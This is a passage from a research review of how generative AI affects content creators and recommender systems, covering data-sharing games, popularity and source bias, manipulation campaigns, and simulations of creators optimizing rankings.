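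But their refusal may not last. Suppose one large creator has 40% of the human work and nine small ones have about 7% each. The platform pays out 30%, and the generator is as strong as all the work it learns from (α = 1). At first the large creator refuses to share its work, because 40% is more than 30%, but the small ones all share theirs. The generator then competes for attention with a strength of 0.6, which cuts the large creator's portion to 0.4 / 1.6, or 25%. This is below 30%, so the large creator shares its work too.

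All ten creators end up worse off. The generator takes half the attention and the platform returns 30% of the income from that half to the creators, so if output and total traffic stay the same, each creator's income falls by 35%. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

Creators have less leverage from withholding their work from the generator as a platform grows. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that, for a broad class of costs, any payout fraction above zero makes full sharing an equilibrium if there are enough creators. Creators also have less reason to withhold their work if the generator already has older data, because it competes with them either way. But a lower payout fraction has a drawback for the platform, because it reduces the total quality of what creators make when their costs are identical.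 In simulations, platforms with powerful generators did best by paying more than the minimum needed for everyone to share.

Paying creators for training data can also remove a platform's reason to preserve their sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace like Shutterstock, where a customer can either buy a creator's picture or prompt a generator trained on the creators' work. The model has two creators, one better than the other, and the platform sets the prices. A creator who leaves takes their training data with them.

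If the platform doesn't pay for data, the weaker creator stays only while sales cover the cost of participating. The platform therefore keeps the price of handmade pictures low enough for that creator to sell some. If it does pay, the weaker creator stays for the data income, and the platform can raise the price and steer customers to the generator. In the paper's main numerical example, the formulas give these shares of customers:

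| | Before the generator | Unpaid data | Paid data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from the weaker creator | 12.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Buy from the better creator | 42.5% | 35% | 7.5% |
| Use the generator | – | 60% | 92.5% |
| Buy nothing | 45% | 0% | 0% |

The generator's quality and price are the same in the last two columns. Both creators earn more when the platform pays for data, so they keep their income even though they lose their customers. Customers are worse off because handmade pictures cost more and the generator's price equals the full value of its pictures to them.

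The protection in the unpaid case works because the platform needs both creators. On a site with a million contributors, losing one would barely affect the generator, so the platform would have little reason to protect that person's sales. A free feed also has no prices to raise, although its ranking could steer viewers in a similar way.

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) shows how this bargaining power disappears when the generator has another source of data. In the paper's example, a media company competes with a generator for an audience worth 1, and the generator's owner can buy equivalent data from experts for 0.32. If the company shares nothing, the owner buys all the data from experts and takes the whole audience. The company does better by giving away 68% of its data and paying the owner 0.068 to accept it. More expert data is then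 no longer worth its price to the owner, so the company keeps 32% of the audience and ends up with 0.252 after the payment, instead of nothing.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | What happens to human creators | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, outside generator | All stay, but produce and earn less | The generator needs their current work |
| Yao and colleagues, generator open to all | The least efficient switch to it | Handwork costs them too much |
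| Esmaeili and colleagues, news | Can stay indefinitely | Training data goes out of date |
| Esmaeili and colleagues, lasting topics | Eventually leave | The generator catches up and keeps what it learned |
| Chaimanowong | Work by hand only in neglected niches, if it is cheap enough | Generated items are equally good but badly distributed |
| Keinan and Ben-Porat | Stay, and often share their work | Small amounts of work cost little, and sharing pays |
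| Luo and colleagues, paid data | Stay, but the weaker one sells only data | The platform needs the data but not the sales |

The clearest disagreement is over what happens to the generator when people stop making content. If it gets worse, their work becomes valuable again and some of them return. If it keeps what it has learned, they lose that protection and stay only where they are cheaper or better than the generator, or serve viewers it misses. Even if the generator depends on new human work, it may not depend on any particular person's, so human creators can survive as a group while most individuals leave.

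The size of the audience matters most in the contest where everyone can use the generator. If new content draws in new viewers, more people can keep working by hand, but with a fixed audience, each generator user takes attention from somebody else. Keinan and Ben-Porat's main model is favourable to people because it assumes that only human work attracts traffic. They also analyse a version in which generated content attracts viewers too, and find that creators still share when the payout is high enough.

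Chaimanowong assumes that generated and handmade work are equal in quality, which puts handmade work at a disadvantage. Viewers who prefer human work would weaken the result, but in the example with a cost of 0.4, their preference would have to be strong. A handmade retriever picture would need to earn 1.6 times as much as a generated one before anyone in that niche went back to making pictures by hand.

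Like most of the earlier games, Chaimanowong's model limits each creator to one item, which favours working by hand. Suppose instead that each generator user posts ten pictures and each person working by hand posts one. If everyone else uses the generator, a retriever picture earns 0.25 and a Shiba Inu picture earns 0.50. Ten generated pictures earn a total of 3.0, so nobody would draw even the neglected Shiba Inus by hand, even if the work cost them nothing.

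## How the recommender's own learning feeds the loop

Like creators, the recommender's training feeds the loop, because the recommender learns from people's reactions to the items it chose to show them. It gets no reactions to items it never shows, and the clicks on items it frequently shows can be mistaken for evidence of merit. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, identifies the live system as a major source of bias in the data that researchers later learn from.

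### Popularity bias

Suppose two videos, A and B, are equally good, and each gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it. On the first day, the feed happens to show A 600 times and B 400 times, so A gets 60 clicks and B gets 40.

If the recommender divides the next day's showings in proportion to clicks, A keeps about 60% of them indefinitely. The accident becomes permanent but doesn't grow. Ranked feeds usually favor the leader more strongly than this, because attention concentrates at the top of the list. If showings are instead proportional to the square of the previous day's clicks, the gap widens quickly:

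| Day | Showings of A | Showings of B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 835 | 165 | 84 | 16 |
| 4 | 962 | 38 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 998 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

This is popularity bias: the recommender shows popular items more than their appeal justifies.

Dividing clicks by showings would give a click-through rate of 10% for both videos. But measured rates can also mislead when initial exposure is unequal. Say the feed has shown A 1,000 times and B only 20 times. A's measured rate will be close to 10%, but there is a 39% chance that B has at most one click, and so a measured rate of 5% or less. A recommender that always shows the video with the higher measured rate would then drop B, and without further showings it would have no data to correct the mistake. If B had been lucky instead, further showings would have brought its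 measured rate back towards 10%, so this recommender tends to correct overestimates but can leave underestimates in place.

According to the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), simulations show that the loop makes popular items more popular and unpopular ones less so. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found that the loop generally affected users in a minority group more strongly. Repeated exposure may also change what people like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the role of users' changing interests separately from the recommender's behavior.

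How much the loop concentrates attention depends on the recommendation model. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories to simulate two years of shopping under several recommenders. They retrained the recommenders as purchases accumulated. When shoppers always followed the recommendations, LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by as much as 110%. Under NeuMF, the most accurate model tested, overlap fell by up to 33%, and purchases were spread about as evenly across categories as without recommendations.

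Concentration is therefore not simply a consequence of accuracy. Individual shoppers would also find it hard to notice, because each shopper's own purchases became more varied even under LightGCN. These results depend partly on an assumed model of how people shop when they ignore recommendations.

Some newer recommenders generate an item's identifier much as a language model generates a word. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites work showing that these recommenders also under-recommend rarely seen items.

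### Source bias

When a recommender has few reactions to an item, it has to rely more on the item's content. This could give generated items an advantage before anyone has clicked on them.

The first evidence came from search. A neural retriever turns a query and a document into lists of numbers and compares them, much as X does to find candidate posts. In 2024, *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* reported that such models tended to rank machine-written documents higher, and named this source bias. The usual test mixes human passages with machine rewrites that have the same meaning. Researchers score the ranking once with only the human versions counted as correct and once with only the machine versions, then calculate

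relative Δ = (human score − machine score) / (average of the two) × 100%

A negative number means that the machine versions rank higher. For example, scores of 15.3 and 24.7 give −47%.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, extended the test to recommenders. They used Amazon data on three kinds of product:

| | Health | Beauty | Sports |
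|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 18,036 | 11,391 | 16,639 |
| Products | 13,972 | 11,897 | 13,089 |
| Interactions | 346,355 | 198,502 | 296,337 |

Four language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, rewrote the product descriptions. Four recommenders then used the descriptions to predict which product each user would review next. The experiment had three stages:

1. Machine-written descriptions appear only among the candidates. The recommenders often ranked them above the originals.
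2. They also enter users' histories, because simulated users click on them. The preference for machine text grew.
3. They also enter the training data. The preference grew again, and recommendations became less accurate as the share of machine text rose.

As a simplified example, suppose the recommender describes a product by two numbers, one for its subject and one for the polish of its wording, and scores it by the dot product with the average of the user's history. The human description of a yoga mat is (1, 0), and the machine rewrite is (1, 0.2). For a user whose history averages (1, 0), both versions score 1. If half of that history becomes machine-written, the average shifts to (1, 0.1), and the rewrite scores 1.02 while the original stays at 1. The rewrite now ranks first and gets more clicks. Retraining on those clicks then makes the model associate polish with clicks.

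The clicks came from four standard click models, so the experiment shows how these recommenders respond to a certain pattern of clicks but didn't test whether people would click that way. Still, it suggests that a seller could make a product more visible by having a language model rewrite its description.

### Newer tests and reversals

Two studies from 2026 suggest that source bias comes largely from retrievers' training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested models before and after training on MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. The table gives relative Δ for the top-ranked result on scientific claims (SciFact) and general questions (NQ320K).

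| Model | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |

Contriever ranked human text higher on both sets until it had this training. E5 started with opposite preferences on the two sets and ranked machine text higher on both after training, although the training weakened its already extreme preference on SciFact. The gaps are much smaller when more than the first result is counted. Over the top five, Contriever's figures after training were −5.5 and −6.5.

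Training on smaller sets of human text from the same field had inconsistent effects, but training on machine-written versions produced a strong preference for machine text, which the last stage of the loop would require.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels favored machine-written text on every dataset, and 61 of the 70 differences were statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. SimCSE, one of these eight, favored human-written text on 13 datasets, but after training on MS MARCO it favored machine-written text on 13 and was neutral on the other.

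Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for machine text to the labelled data they learn from. Passages labelled relevant tend to have more predictable wording and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine text tends to have the same features, so a retriever that learns to use them as a proxy for relevance will also favor machine text. In the retrievers' numerical representations, the average shift from human to machine text points partly in the same direction as the shift from irrelevant to relevant passages.

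Predictability alone, however, explains little. More predictable passages tended to get higher retrieval scores in Huang and colleagues' tests, though the correlation was only about 0.02 to 0.03. When Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the retrievers' own representations, it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Whether the writer and ranker use the same language model also matters. Nachimovsky and colleagues found that a language model was less able to promote its document when the ranker used a different one.

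There are several ways to reduce the bias:

- **Change the training examples.** Retrievers learn by contrasting relevant passages with irrelevant ones. When Huang and colleagues drew the irrelevant examples from passages that were relevant to other queries, both sides had similar wording. The average preference for machine text fell from 0.097 to 0.023, but retrieval became less accurate.
- **Remove the machine-text direction.** If n is the average direction from human to machine text, scaled to length 1, a passage's vector v becomes v − ⟨v, n⟩n, where ⟨v, n⟩ is the sum of entry-by-entry products. In the yoga mat example, this turns (1, 0.2) back into (1, 0). On five datasets, the correction left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the retriever.
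- **Align each item with its rewrite.** Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the training descriptions and penalized the recommender for representing an item and its rewrite differently. This kept rankings roughly neutral as the share of machine text changed. Earlier corrections had failed once the loop was running.

The newer tests cover search engines, which match text to a query. A feed can rely less on an item's wording once the item has many reactions, so source bias probably matters most for new items.

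### From planted accounts to ordinary feeds

A creator can also supply the early reactions. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates a campaign in which planted accounts interact with target items to get the recommender to show those items to other users. The main experiments had 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, 40 of them targets. In each of 30 rounds, the planted accounts interacted with targets, and the recommender updated its scores and showed every ordinary user ten items. It then updated the scores again using those users' simulated reactions.

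The main measure is the algorithmic penetration rate:

APR = places held by targets in ordinary users' lists / all places in those lists

Li and colleagues subtract the rate measured in a matched run with the same targets but no campaign. The table gives the increase in percentage points for the more concentrated of their two campaigns, which planted 1,120 interactions.

| Data | Random ranking | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by several feedback signals |
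|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The campaign took nearly half of the places in the music lists, but only because the ranking responded to the planted activity, which had no effect when the ranking was random.

A recommender that retrains a model can be harder to manipulate. In tests with LightGCN, each campaign promoted one film using fake profiles that interacted with that film and 20 popular ones. At fake-profile ratios of up to 15%, the campaign had essentially no effect on ordinary users' lists. At 25%, it raised the film's share of places by about 3.5 percentage points, which is substantial because a film can take only one place per list. Fake profiles that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect at any ratio, because LightGCN spreads information through shared items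 and these profiles had little connection to ordinary users.

In a separate LightGCN test with 5% fake profiles, the target climbed about 1,250 places in the ranking but didn't enter any top 20. The campaign would have looked successful judged by rank alone, so it helps to measure what users see.

Lowering the scores of items with synchronized activity reduced penetration in all six combinations of dataset and feedback-based ranking. Diversifying the lists and penalizing near-duplicates were counterproductive on average, since they could demote the targets' competitors instead. Penalizing popular items had erratic effects and demoted genuinely popular items too. A credibility penalty removed more than 98% of penetration in several cases, but it used the simulator's labels for the targets, which no platform would have.

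The synchronization penalty also relied on perfect information about timing. In practice, it could penalize fan clubs and protest organizers, who also act together. The absolute figures are specific to the simulation, because with a fixed number of planted interactions, the campaign's share of the music lists shrank as the number of ordinary users grew.

### When a language model writes the training data

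Generated material can enter a recommender's training data even if every item in the catalogue is human-made. Some recommenders use a language model to guess users' characteristics, invent interactions for items that have none, or choose the recommendations. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tests one system of each kind on films, books and local businesses.

The simulation trains each system on older records and divides the later ones into five periods. In each period, the system recommends as many items to each user as that user actually consumed. The simulation records these recommendations as if the user had chosen them, then retrains the system on the enlarged record. This is a stress test because the simulated users never reject a recommendation or find anything for themselves.

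The language model's guesses about film viewers differed from the recorded occupation 93% of the time and from the recorded gender 25% of the time. It labelled many users "film critic", an occupation that isn't in the dataset. When a language model chose the recommendations, 4% to 13% of the recommended items did not exist.

Retraining did not correct these errors, but many of them grew little. The occupation error rate stayed above 93%, and the share of film viewers labelled male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. Popularity bias did grow over the five periods. In the system whose language model chose the films, recall (the share of users' real choices that the system recovered) fell by up to 6%.

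Park and colleagues also looked at which item in a user's history this system weighted most when making a recommendation. For 86% to 92% of users, it was one the system had added earlier. They interpret this as self-reinforcement. When half of the added items were instead ones users had actually consumed, the share fell to between 45% and 65%. A model that relied mainly on recent history, with no preference for its own additions, would produce a similar share, so the 86% to 92% may only reflect what the history contained.

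When half of the interactions were kept real, recall on films rose by 24% over the five periods instead of falling. Biases and invented details remained, though generally at lower levels.

### What would break the amplification

Random exposure gives underrated items another chance. In the example with videos A and B, suppose the feed reserves 5% of its 1,000 daily showings and splits them evenly between the two. B then gets at least 25 showings a day, and after 40 days the platform can estimate its click-through rate to within about two percentage points. ByteDance collects this kind of data by reserving traffic to test generated ads. The drawback is that some users see items the recommender predicts they will like less.

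Random exposure is a weaker remedy when new items are easy to generate. If 100,000 new items compete for 1,000 random showings a day, each gets one showing every 100 days on average. An operator who uploads 90% of the new items also gets 90% of the random showings, so random exposure can correct popularity bias and still reward people for posting in volume.

Another approach is to correct the records by dividing each click by the probability that the recommender would show the item. On the first day, A's 60 clicks become 60 / 0.6 = 100, and B's 40 become 40 / 0.4 = 100, so the two videos look equally good. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports that correcting for the loop on real data reduced prediction errors and made recommendations more diverse.

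By the fourth day, however, B has only about 4% of the showings, so each click on it counts as about 27. A single lucky click can distort the estimate, and so can a planted one. An item with no chance of being shown gets no clicks to correct. The method therefore works best when the recommender also shows some items at random.

Training on trusted users would address planted clicks and machine-written feedback. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) found that hotel recommenders trained on human reviews did better than ones trained on AI-generated reviews, even when tested on AI-generated reviews. A platform that can identify reliable human users may therefore get a better recommender by training mainly on their feedback, if their tastes resemble everyone else's. But trusted users can react only to what the recommender shows them, so popularity bias would remain.

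Few corrections have long-run evidence to support them. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a correction over repeated retraining or in live experiments. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as clicks, and not fairness. The review also cites simulations in which corrections worked at first but failed after further retraining.

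## Simulations of many creators adapting over many rounds

A live test of how creators respond to a ranking rule over a year would take a year and affect people whose income depends on the rule, so researchers usually simulate the feedback loop instead. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* describes such simulation as the main way to study long-term feedback when live experiments are infeasible. In several recent simulations, a whole population of creators adapts each round to what did well in earlier rounds.

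### CHASE

Many chatbots search for web pages before answering a question, then cite a few of them. Companies rewrite their pages to get cited, which marketers call generative engine optimization. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates many writers doing this over 20 rounds.

They started from existing documents in six domains: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each domain had 20 queries with five to ten documents per query. A round works like this:

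1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, in shuffled orders, and the simulation averages the ranks.
2. A program measures 25 features of each document, such as its word count, number of paragraphs, density of citations and similarity to the query. A logistic regression finds the five features that best separate the top 10% of documents from the rest. The winners' averages on these five features become the target.
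3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the losing documents, chosen at random, to bring them closer to the target. Its instructions forbid new facts. Winners stay as they are.
4. At the start and after every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The three models come from different companies, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own writing. The researchers repeated the simulation with five random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a run's chance events. They also checked that rank matters for visibility, and found that when Gemini wrote answers with citations, a cited document outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

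The documents move toward the winners by design, so that movement is not a finding. Gao and colleagues instead used a rank correlation to measure whether documents closer to the winning profile were also better. The correlation is 1 if the closest documents are always the best and 0 if closeness and quality are unrelated.

| Domain | Correlation, start | Correlation, end | Change | Quality, start | Quality, end | Change |
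|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.514 | 3.621 | +0.107 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.270 | 2.226 | −0.044 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.018 | 2.838 | −0.180 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.913 | 2.833 | −0.080 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.195 | 2.190 | −0.005 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.032 | 3.029 | −0.003 |

The correlation fell in every domain, while average quality barely changed in news and debate and rose in retail. A small example shows how the correlation can fall without quality falling. Suppose four pages have quality scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and have one, two, three and four headings respectively. A ranker that favors pages with more headings puts the best page first. The writers of the other three pages then add headings until every page has four. The average quality is still 3.5 because no page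 has become worse, but the number of headings no longer works as a proxy for quality.

Closeness to the winning profile was only weakly related to quality from the start. Even in the web domain, where the correlation was highest, it accounted for about 4% of the variation in quality ranks at the start and about 1% by the end. Gao and colleagues conclude that ranking success becomes a less reliable sign of quality. But they measured closeness on five features, and Gemini may have ranked documents on much more than those.

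Some domains also show signs of real deterioration. The quality of books fell by 0.18 points, the largest change in any domain. In the web domain, average document quality fell by only 0.08 points, but Gemini's answers based on the final documents covered 14.6 percentage points less of a checklist of what a complete answer needs.

### Rewriting toward random targets

Repeated rewriting by a language model might weaken the correlation regardless of the target. To test this, Gao and colleagues reran the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets and three seeds.

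| Domain | Targets taken from winners | Change | Random targets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | −0.047 | 0.096 → 0.097 | +0.001 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | −0.065 | 0.009 → 0.023 | +0.014 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | −0.104 | 0.221 → 0.185 | −0.036 |

The correlation fell further with the winners' targets in all three domains, which suggests that chasing the ranking causes the decline. However, the starting values are a reason for caution, because they differed before anyone had rewritten anything. Debate started at 0.104 in one set of runs, 0.009 in the other, and 0.050 in a third set with a slightly different rule for who rewrites. Chance therefore seems able to move this measure by more than the whole decline in debate, where the main simulation even ended above the control.

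The correlation for news also fluctuated. It was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and 0.060 after 20. The fall across all six domains is better evidence than any single number. If each domain had been equally likely to rise or fall, all six would have fallen only one time in 64.

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented facts in 3.4%. GPT-5.4-mini was not trained on the rankings, unlike the models in *Moloch's Bargain*, which were trained on an audience's votes. The prompt may be partly responsible for the invented facts, since it could include instructions both to quote experts and not to invent quotes.

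The audit found no increase in errors over time, but it compared each rewrite only with the version before it. If a rewrite in round 3 added an invented fact, the audit would not count it as an error when the fact was repeated in round 4. A document that never wins is rewritten about 5.7 times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite has a 3.4% chance of adding an invented fact, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18%.

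### Why CSP's documents converged

The texts hardly became more alike, although the "H" in CHASE stands for homogenization. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between documents for the same query rose by at most 0.014, and in retail it fell.

The language models in the CSP contests converged by mimicking winners, as human authors do. Mordo and colleagues created 22 sets of contests, varying the agents' model, their prompt and the ranker. Agents revised their documents less and less over the rounds, and those built on Gemma 2 settled fastest. Agents that saw whole past rankings copied more than those that saw only selected pairs of documents.

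Mordo and colleagues found similar amounts of copying with two neural retrievers and with BM25, an older ranking formula based on matching words. This makes sense if agents mostly imitate, since they can copy the top document whichever ranker is used.

The quality of top-ranked documents fell slightly over the 30 rounds in the five-player contests. Crowd workers labelled these documents as valid, keyword-stuffed or spam, and the number of "valid" votes gradually declined. They didn't label lower-ranked documents, so the results don't show whether the quality of those changed.

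CSP's agents could read their rivals' documents, whereas CHASE's rewriter received only target values for five features. Pages about a tent and a stove can both grow to eight paragraphs and remain quite different, but they become alike if one borrows the other's sentences.

### Creators who see only their own results

Creators on a feed know much less than either kind of simulated writer because they have detailed statistics only for their own posts. Xiaopeng Ye and colleagues built CreAgent, a language-model simulation of creators, to account for this difference.

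CreAgent is meant to evaluate recommenders more realistically, not to measure convergence, but its assumption that creators have limited information affects how they would converge. Suppose a creator's cat videos average 500 clicks and their carpentry videos 100. The creator will make more cat videos, even if the platform's records show thousands of people searching in vain for cooking videos, which this creator has never tried making. Creators with limited information tend to repeat their own past successes instead of converging on a common winner, so the catalogue can stay varied and still match demand badly.

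In *Towards Long-Term User Welfare in Recommender Systems via Creator-Oriented Information Revelation*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) then studied whether a platform could help by sharing information with creators. In their model, the platform can suggest a genre to each creator at the start of a round. Creator i follows the suggestion with probability d<sub>i</sub>, a measure of trust. Otherwise the creator uses a simple rule, such as repeating their most popular genre. Each creator then posts one item, and users click on it or skip it.

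The platform uses reinforcement learning to find which suggestions lead to the most clicks over many rounds, given what each creator made in the previous round and how much they seem to trust the platform. In simulations based on two real datasets, this produced more clicks in the long run than either changing the ranking to give creators fairer exposure or using simpler kinds of suggestion.

Whether suggestions make creators more alike depends on how the platform uses them. If it tells 100 creators to make cooking videos and their average trust is 0.7, about 70 will do so at once. If it divides ten different suggestions among them, about 70 will still follow, but they will be spread across ten genres. TikTok already suggests trending content to creators, which is closer to giving everyone the same suggestion.

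### A digital twin of a short-video platform

A digital twin is a software replica of a system that lets engineers try out changes. In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one with viewers, creators, a recommender and virtual gifts that viewers can send to creators.

The simulation represents each video as a record of attributes, with no actual footage. A pet video, for example, has a length of about 12 seconds, a viral potential of 0.8 and scores for its quality and its opening hook. If the hook is too weak, the viewer swipes away. Otherwise the program draws a watch time that depends partly on how well the video fits the viewer's tastes. Those tastes then shift toward videos the viewer liked or mostly finished, and away from ones they skipped within three seconds.

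In one experiment, creators received three-day posting plans either from a fixed template or from GPT-4, which was given the results of a creator's last five videos and the top three trending hashtags. The table gives the average across runs and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation, which measures how much runs differed. The measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one creator gets everything.

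| | Template plans | GPT-4 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time, seconds | 9.680 ± 0.114 | 9.668 ± 0.084 |
| Gift revenue | 5,491 ± 353 | 5,690 ± 484 |
| Inequality of gifts | 0.624 ± 0.058 | 0.584 ± 0.075 |
| Inequality of views | 0.953 ± 0.008 | 0.942 ± 0.016 |

With GPT-4's plans, watch time was unchanged and gift revenue was 3.6% higher, but the revenue difference is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Each column pools 24 runs that share only three random seeds. Even if all 24 were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. However, the researchers varied adoption from 0% to 100%, so the GPT-4 column includes runs in which no creator used GPT-4, which dilutes any real effect. The fall in gift inequality is also smaller than the variation between runs, but it has some further support because inequality fell with each increase in adoption.

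The simulation's design may explain why watch time didn't change. In a separate test, replacing template captions with ones from a language model had almost no effect on viewing, because the simulated viewers barely respond to captions. A planner therefore can't increase watch time much by writing better captions.

In the other experiment, the platform tried to steer trends. One version boosted hashtags by fixed rules once they were rising. Another used GPT-4 to predict which hashtags would become popular and boosted them in advance.

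| | No intervention | Fixed rules | GPT-4 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of views | 0.886 ± 0.023 | 0.893 ± 0.023 | 0.964 ± 0.003 |
| Watch time, seconds | 9.656 ± 0.057 | 9.674 ± 0.079 | 9.785 ± 0.018 |
| Hashtag diversity, bits | 4.469 ± 0.034 | 4.469 ± 0.034 | 4.469 ± 0.034 |

With forecasts, the Gini coefficient for views rose by 0.078, from 0.886 to 0.964. That is more than three times the larger standard deviation, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with three seeds. If a few creators shared all the views equally and the rest got none, a coefficient of 0.886 would mean that 11.4% of creators got views, and 0.964 would mean that only 3.6% did.

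In return, watch time rose by 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues call this higher engagement without a filter bubble, because hashtag diversity stayed the same. But the diversity figures, including their spread, are identical to three decimal places in all three columns. This suggests the figures measure the diversity of the hashtags creators posted, which the boosts didn't affect, rather than those people watched.

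The forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A hashtag that GPT-4 picks gets a boost, the boost brings views, and the views confirm the forecast, as in performative prediction. A simple formula that boosted hashtags as early might concentrate views just as much. The study didn't include one, so the result is better evidence about the effects of early boosting than about language models.

### Why the results differ

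| | CHASE | CSP | Digital twin | Genre suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | Fixed language model | Fixed text-matching rule | Fixed formula, with changing tastes and popularity | Any recommender |
| What creators learn from | Five features of winners | Rivals' texts and ranks | Own results and top hashtags | Own clicks and the platform's suggestions |
| How far they plan | Next round | Next round | Three days | Next item |
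| What they make | One document, revised | One document, revised | New videos | One new item per round |
| Audience | None | None | Simulated | Simulated |

A fixed ranker doesn't respond to what creators do. In the example with four pages, a ranker retrained on readers' clicks would give headings less weight, because they would no longer predict clicks. The writers would then have to find something else to imitate. Retraining can also make things worse. In CoSimRec, the recommender's updates carried planted activity to ordinary users. CHASE can't show which of these effects would dominate, because its ranker is never retrained.

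People's tastes can change too. In *User-Creator Feature Dynamics in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues prove that a recommender that influences both users' tastes and creators' output is guaranteed to polarize in their model, which reduces diversity. CHASE and CSP don't model changing tastes, so if the theorem describes real platforms, both leave out one of the forces that reduce variety.

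CHASE's writers also respond to the latest winners without considering that everyone else is getting the same advice. A writer who expected 99 rivals to add headings might try something rarer. The digital twin's planner plans three days ahead, but it doesn't account for rivals' choices either, and it offers all creators the same three trending hashtags. Zhang and colleagues found no stable advantage for early adopters.

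Creators in these simulations learn to rank higher, but they can't respond to cheap production by posting more. CHASE and CSP give each author one document, the creators who receive genre suggestions post one item per round, and the twin fixes at the start how often each person tends to post. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about an operator who uploads a thousand videos because each one costs almost nothing.

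### What simulated users and language-model judges can establish

Simulations are good at isolating causes. If an effect appears only when one rule changes, that change caused it within the simulation. A real platform could not make half of its creators imitate arbitrary features for comparison, as CHASE did with random targets, or run the same month twice, with and without trend forecasts.

The size of an effect is much harder to carry over to a real platform. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the simulated viewers' personas instead of generating them from a template, average watch time fell from about 9.76 to 8.17 seconds, or 16%. This change in how the simulation was built had roughly 12 times the effect of the trend forecasts. Comparing two policies on the same personas avoids part of this problem, but only if template and GPT-4 personas would respond to the policies in the same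 way.

The new personas also watched less of each video (28% on average, compared with 34%), but their sessions were just as long. Real people who like a feed less may close the app, and a simulation that leaves this out will understate the harm a bad feed does to the platform.

Checking a simulator against reality is an unsolved problem. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System*, coauthored by researchers at Kuaishou, criticizes existing simulators because their models of users' preferences are opaque and because they cannot evaluate their own accuracy. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommenders that use language-model agents, lists the calibration of simulated users as an unresolved issue in the field.

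A common way to check a simulator is to see whether it reproduces familiar patterns. *Beyond Static Testbeds* presents a simulated marketplace where merchants reply to customers, and cites as evidence of its realism that brand loyalty and the Matthew effect, in which popular items become more popular, both emerged. This is a weak test, because the popularity-bias example with two equally good videos produced the Matthew effect without any simulated people. A simulator would be more convincing if it predicted the result of a live experiment before anyone knew it.

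For CHASE, three annotators rated 60 documents, and their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with those of Claude, the language-model judge. Random errors by the judge would weaken the measured link between quality and the winning profile in every round, so they wouldn't by themselves produce a decline. A consistent bias, such as one toward tidy formatting, would be a bigger problem, because scores would rise as writers added headings and bold text, regardless of the content. Retail, the only domain where measured quality rose, was also where winners stood out most clearly by their structure.

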